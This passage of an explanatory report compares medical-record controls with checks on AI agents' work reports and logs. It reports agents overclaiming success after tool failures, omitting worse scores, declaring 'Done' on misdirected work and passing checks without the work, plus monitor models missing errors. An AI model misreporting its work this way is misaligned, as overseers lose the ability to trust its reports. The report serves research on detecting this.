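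Bell and colleagues did not compare the patients' accounts with their charts, so some of the reported mistakes may have been misunderstandings or disagreements. Patients can also miss errors. Those who had read at least four notes were about three times as likely to report a serious mistake as those who had read only one, partly because they had more chances to find one. Sicker patients and those with more education also reported more. A hospital that relied on patients to correct its records might therefore have more accurate charts for its better-educated patients.

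Patients who found mistakes in their records did not always get them corrected. Some said their doctor fixed the record immediately. Others said that a correction took months, that staff told them it was impossible, or that nobody replied. The survey did not measure how many mistakes the health systems corrected.

The Swedish region of Uppsala, which has about 400,000 inhabitants, let patients comment on their notes, but staff had no legal duty to read the comments. Patients had to switch the function on every time they logged in, and sharing a comment made a small symbol appear in the record. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) found that only 659 patients shared comments between 2015 and 2021. Of the 1,655 usable comments, 590 (35.7%), or about 100 a year, reported something wrong or missing in the record. Many of the others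 were requests or complaints about care, so staff who did look would have had to search for the corrections. The function disappeared at the end of 2021, when the patient portal's technology changed, and has not returned.

The records may have been inaccurate despite the low number of comments. Hagström and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of Swedish patients in general care had found errors in their records. A simple button for reporting a mistake, with a named person responsible for answering, might get a better response, but the Uppsala study did not test one.

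### Policies and training

In February 2016 the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety, the group that ECRI convened, released four recommendations on copying:

1. Make copied text easy to identify, so that authors can check it before they sign.
2. Make its provenance readily available, including the original author, source, date and time.
3. Train staff to copy safely.
4. Monitor and measure copying regularly.

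The group wanted to keep the benefits of copying, but according to Tsou and colleagues, the experts it consulted agreed that nobody should ever copy a signature line, copy text from one patient's chart to another's, or copy anything without reading and editing it. The group also published a toolkit with model policies, training checklists and audit forms.

No one knows how many hospitals follow the recommendations. When the Inspector General surveyed hospitals, before the recommendations existed, only 24% had any policy on copying. Members of the Partnership thought they could readily adopt the recommendation on training and its accompanying policies, which few organizations had at the time. The Joint Commission repeated all four recommendations in 2021, but as advice rather than as a requirement for accreditation. It noted that marking copied text would require new software functions and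 that monitoring probably would too.

The recommendations are sensible, but nobody has shown that they reduce errors. No study appears to have compared hospitals that adopted them with hospitals that did not. The group based them on a literature review, 12 safety reports and expert judgment.

Training alone may have some effect. Copying in Taipei was falling while the hospital was only educating its staff, and interns who heard the lecture but did not use the template wrote notes about 10% shorter than before. Both changes could have other explanations, including the interns' growing experience and the large share of their notes that came from one hospital.

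Grattan and colleagues doubt that a single teaching session can overcome the daily pressure to finish notes quickly. They propose repeated training with simulated charts that contain the kinds of errors they found, so clinicians can see the consequences without risk to patients. They also want hospitals to check for copied text in every investigation of patient harm. These checks would supply some of the missing evidence on harm, though they would not prevent errors directly.

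Another approach is to change the reasons for copying. The 2021 payment reform removed one incentive to pad office notes but left the time pressure in place. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a ban on copying could scatter information more widely across the record.

### The controls ranked by evidence

The ranking below reflects how well studies have tested each control, not how useful it might be. A low rank usually means that a control hasn't been tested, not that it failed.

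| Rank | Control | Outcomes measured | Comparison | How long the effect lasted | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redesigned template, usually with training | Length, copied share, writing time, rated quality | Mostly before and after, plus two randomized studies | A few months in the main projects | Shorter notes and less copying, with mixed results for accuracy |
| 2 | Blocking notes that match earlier ones | Copying, readmissions, deaths, length of stay | Before and after at one hospital | Two and a half years | Lower copying during the block, from an uncertain cause |
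| 3 | Patients reading their notes | Mistakes that patients reported | None | Unknown | Patients notice apparent errors, but the share corrected is unknown |
| 4 | Policies and training alone | Copying and length, as part of studies of other controls | None that isolates training | Unknown | A possible small reduction in copying |
| 5 | Monitoring each clinician's copying | Amount of copying | None | Unknown | A large health system can do it |
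| 6 | Marking copied text and its source | None | None | Unknown | The software exists, but some systems slowed down |
| 7 | Access logs | None related to accuracy | None | Unknown | A record of who opened a note, not of whether it is true |

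## Which of these controls work for agents' logs and attestations?

The best-supported controls for AI agents are a report with fixed fields and an automatic comparison of each claim with the agent's records. In one experiment, fixed fields cut false reports of success after a tool failure from 22.8% to 0.8%. An automatic checker caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, but nobody has tested whether developers make better decisions when they use it. Most of the other medical controls have agent counterparts that are untested or have uncertain effects.

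| Control in medicine | Counterpart for agents | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting stock text | Barring phrases such as "all clean" | Untested, although clearer tool messages reduced some overclaiming |
| Shorter note templates | A report with fixed fields | Far fewer false success claims after tool failures; effect of length alone untested |
| Marking where text came from | A link from each claim to a recorded action | Better answers from search agents; effect on human readers untested |
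| Auditing a sample of notes | Checking a sample of reports against the log | Untested as a way to reduce errors |
| Patients reading their notes | Users or software that can see the result | Slightly fewer false completions on phone tasks, possibly by chance; users' detection rate untested |

### Stock text and report formats

A hospital can block a note that closely matches an earlier one, but agents usually compose new sentences for each report, so the same rule would catch little. A developer could instead bar an agent from writing "all clean" unless a full check had run. This rule is untested, and an agent might make the same claim in other words, such as "no problems remain".

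Agents read a lot of stock text because their tools print standard messages. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares agents that received misleading messages with agents that received clear ones. Agents given misleading messages overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of error. Clear messages reduced errors about the scope of a search to 8%, about completeness to 0% and about uncertainty to 20%. Errors about a result's source stayed at 94%. Agents presented a document's ID as the ID of a scan even when the tool had labeled it correctly.

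The evidence for a fixed report format is stronger. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examines what six models told users after a tool failed. Some received no special instruction, some were asked in general terms to be transparent, and some had to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human annotators judged the 3,600 responses.

| Instruction | False claim of success | Invented detail | Useful response |
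|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Be transparent | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Four fields | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The experiment tested the four fields together, so it does not show which of them mattered. The effect may also be smaller when no tool reports a failure and the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished. Smyth and colleagues prompted agents to explain how they had scoped their file reviews, but four-fifths of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

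An agent can, however, shorten a report by leaving out bad news. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which it had recorded worse results than before. Yang and colleagues warn that a scoring system that penalizes only false claims would reward such omissions.

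### Linking claims to recorded actions

Several 2026 projects tie each claim in a report to the action behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) copies an agent's session and has a model group the records into units, such as a command with its output. The model then adds labelled links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer follows the links from a claim back to the original records.

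In one of Kim and colleagues' two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library and its tests passed. The agent then noticed that the function might mishandle missing data and added a safeguard and another test. The final report mentioned one passing test run, while the graph showed which test had covered which behavior. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers who used the graph found more errors. They caution that the model can draw the wrong links, so reviewers still need the original records.

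Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, did measure an effect, but on the agents rather than their readers. They gave search agents questions with several conditions, such as identifying a singer who meets four requirements. After each search, a tracker called LiveLedger recorded whether the evidence satisfied each condition, refuted it or left it unknown. The agent saw this record before its next step.

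At best, LiveLedger reduced the number of answers with at least one unsupported condition by 26.5% and raised accuracy by 11.6%. Ko and colleagues identified the unsupported answers with a similar ledger, which might favor an agent that had followed one. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because it depends on whether the answer was right.

Someone can also move a link, so that a genuine quotation and log are attached to a claim from another run. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a receipt that binds together the exact words of the claim, the source passage and its version, and the log up to that point. The receipt contains hashes, short codes computed from a text that change if the text is altered.

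The receipts exposed 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate substitutions. When Hu and colleagues attached a receipt to a different claim, the combined check caught 99% of the swaps, while checking a citation and a log stored separately caught 18%. But a valid receipt does not prove that the source supports the claim. In another test, the system accepted all 16 claims that they had written to fool its simple word-matching check for support. The method also assumes that the software recording the log is trustworthy.

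Missing records need a different control. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a system that lists the evidence required for each claim about an agent's performance and withholds a verdict if any of it is missing. The system reproduced the results of a manual audit of 1,392 past records. In 30 new transactions, it distinguished those with complete evidence from those missing the final record.

### Rewriting "Done"

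The agent that reported "Done" had sent its work to the wrong place, which a more detailed report could have revealed. The user wanted it to update a pull request, which drew its contents from a branch (a separate line of changes) in a contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but pushed (uploaded) the result to a new branch in the main project.

Yang and colleagues propose that each claim name the version it concerns, the conditions of any check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. A report along these lines, with invented times, might look like this:

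| Claim | Target | Evidence | Time | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged the changes | Agent's working copy | Record of the merge | 2:02 p.m. | Whether the merged code works |
| Passed 225 tests | Agent's working copy | Test output | 2:06 p.m. | Behavior outside the tests |
| Pushed the merged code | New branch in the main project | Output of the push command | 2:08 p.m. | Whether the pull request uses this branch |
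| Updated the pull request | Branch in the contributor's copy | None | None | Whether the new code arrived and the conflicts are gone |

The error is visible in the last line, which has no evidence and whose target is not the branch the agent pushed to. To supply the evidence, the agent would have had to open the pull request, where it would have found the old version. In the real case, the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the expected branch name, but to the main project, and the pull request still did not change. It then found the contributor's copy, pushed the code there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

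The time column would be more useful in the "deployed and healthy" case, because it could show that the health check ran before the new version started.

An agent that thinks a push completes the job might omit the last line, or cite the push as evidence for it. Software could reduce this risk by creating a line for each requested outcome before the work starts, so that an outcome without evidence leaves a visible blank. No one has tested how such reports affect readers.

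### FaithDetector and sampling audits

Hospitals often audit a sample of notes, and a company could do the same with agents' reports. Suppose its agents write 300 reports a week and 37% contain an unfaithful claim, as in the sample described earlier. An audit of 30 reports would find about 11 of the 111 faulty ones and leave about 100 uncorrected. The audit would give a rough estimate of the error rate, but no one has tested whether it would make later reports more accurate.

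Auditors with little time could start with reports that claim success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

An automatic checker could examine every report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and it works in four steps:

1. It receives a complete report and the conversation, commands and outputs that came before it.
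2. It picks out the claims that someone could check.
3. It compares each claim with the records, looking for the four kinds of error in the researchers' classification, such as overstated success or evidence from the wrong version.
4. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and returns the passage, the relevant evidence and a reason.

FaithDetector's input does not include anything that happened after the report, such as a user's complaint. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods against their own labels for 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

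| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision: share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and is low if either of them is low:

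F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of claim, so FaithDetector's 93.06% is partly due to its success in recognizing accurate claims, which is the easier task. The 86.98% recall matters more to someone worried about accepting a false claim.

At the rates in this sample, 1,000 unfaithful claims would appear alongside about 3,870 faithful ones.

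| Result | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 870 | 597 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 130 | 403 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 87 | 161 |
| Unfaithful share of the claims not flagged | 3.3% | 9.8% |

A reader who trusted every claim FaithDetector did not flag would accept 130 of the 1,000 unfaithful ones. That is a large improvement, since about one claim in five was unfaithful before the check. But one missed claim, such as a false statement that a security fix is live, could matter more than hundreds of correct flags.

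FaithDetector correctly flagged a report that described a list with "infinite scroll" when the code had a "Load more" button. The plain request missed this error. FaithDetector also wrongly flagged a routine installation that normally creates a particular file, because the agent had not confirmed afterward that the file existed.

The comparison does not show whether the improvement came from the error categories or from some other part of the method. The researchers' labels may also share some of FaithDetector's mistakes. The method cannot catch omissions.

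### Readers who can see the result

Patients can notice a false entry because they were at the visit. An agent's user may likewise see that a program still crashes or that a pull request still has conflicts. No study has measured what share of agents' false claims users catch.

Software can also act as an independent reader if it can observe the result itself. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates apps on a phone. Other software on the phone records the last screen of every app and what each tap changed. When the agent claims to have finished, a model checks the claim against these records.

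In a test on 116 tasks, 9 of 112 completion claims (8.0%) were false in the one trial without the check, and 16 of 299 accepted claims (5.4%) were false in the three trials with it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The check rejected another 61 claims, after which the agent completed 40 of the tasks and reported failure on the other 21. The overall success rate did not rise with the check (it averaged 86.5%, compared with 89.7% without it), so some of those 40 tasks may already have been complete when the check rejected the claims.

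### What an agent's log can prove

A log can settle disputes that a bedside note could not. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims, and the records were clear enough to classify 339 of them (86%). They had already excluded cases with missing source material, so the share would be lower with poorer records.

But a log that proves a check ran doesn't prove that the check covered the claim. Smyth and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the file reviews where agents opened every file, the agent had read less than half of the text. A log entry for each file would support the claim "I opened every file" but not "I reviewed every file".

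Ying and colleagues encountered the same problem when they asked an agent to hide every listing marked as sold. It hid one of the six and reported that it had finished. A model that checked only the final screen accepted the report, because the other five listings were further down the list. The researchers then had the phone record whether the agent had reached the end of the list, and the task succeeded in all five later runs.

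An agent can sometimes pass a check without doing the work, even if it cannot edit the check. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system in which a task counts as finished only after it passes a check that the agent cannot edit. The result goes into a log that reveals any later change. The researchers still found 47 checks in their own published code that passed when the work was missing, so an agent could have passed by deleting the file.

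One of these checks was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search from a list of real cases, so it never examined an invented citation to an unfamiliar series of court reports. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged files in one test, but they missed 23.3% when the researchers introduced new kinds of damage. The first test mainly showed that the checks could catch errors already used to improve them.

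### When the checker makes the same mistake

Many of these controls use one model to check another, and both may accept the same plausible but wrong statement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave numbers from agents' research papers to Claude Opus 5.5, along with the most likely sources in the agents' files. The model approved 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong source.

A second checker helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 13% of unfaithful claims, both will miss about 17 in 1,000 when their errors are independent (0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 1.7%), but 130 in 1,000 when they always miss the same claims. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that keeping an agent and its checker separate does not make their errors independent, especially when models write both.

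Combining different kinds of checker is more promising. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran their own matching program, which tests whether nearby wrong values would fit a number's context just as well. The program and Claude both approved 52 numbers and were right about 51 of them, but those 51 were only about half of the 94 traceable numbers.

A failed check is also weak evidence that a claim is false. In a sample not used to develop the program, about 57% of the numbers it could not confirm were in fact traceable. A company that treated every unconfirmed number as false would reject a lot of accurate work.

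Bhardwaj and colleagues count a model's approval only if the work also passes a fixed test. The model can still reject good work, but it cannot approve bad work that the test has rejected.

### Who answers for an agent's statement?

A physician who signs a false note can lose a license or face a lawsuit. An agent risks nothing of its own when it states that it checked a proof line by line, so the statement is useful mainly as a pointer to records that someone else can check.

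Developers can also use training to attach consequences to inaccurate reports. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a report's accuracy separately from task success, so that an agent earns no credit for claiming more than it did. They warn that training against an imperfect detector might teach agents to write false claims that the detector misses. Nobody has yet shown that this training makes reports more accurate without reducing how much work agents complete.

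A person therefore still has to take responsibility for consequential decisions, such as releasing software. But a manager who approves a release after reading only the agent's report is much like a supervisor who signs a resident's note without seeing the patient. The approval would be better evidence if it listed what the manager had personally checked.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and some safety components of regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months,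 unless other law sets a different period.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

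Being an agent does not in itself make an ordinary coding agent high-risk, so many of the systems discussed here will fall outside these duties. Article 12 also covers only the event log and does not require anyone to compare it with the agent's own report. A provider could comply fully even if its agent reported "Done" on unfinished work, although an investigator might later be able to use the log to show that the report was wrong.
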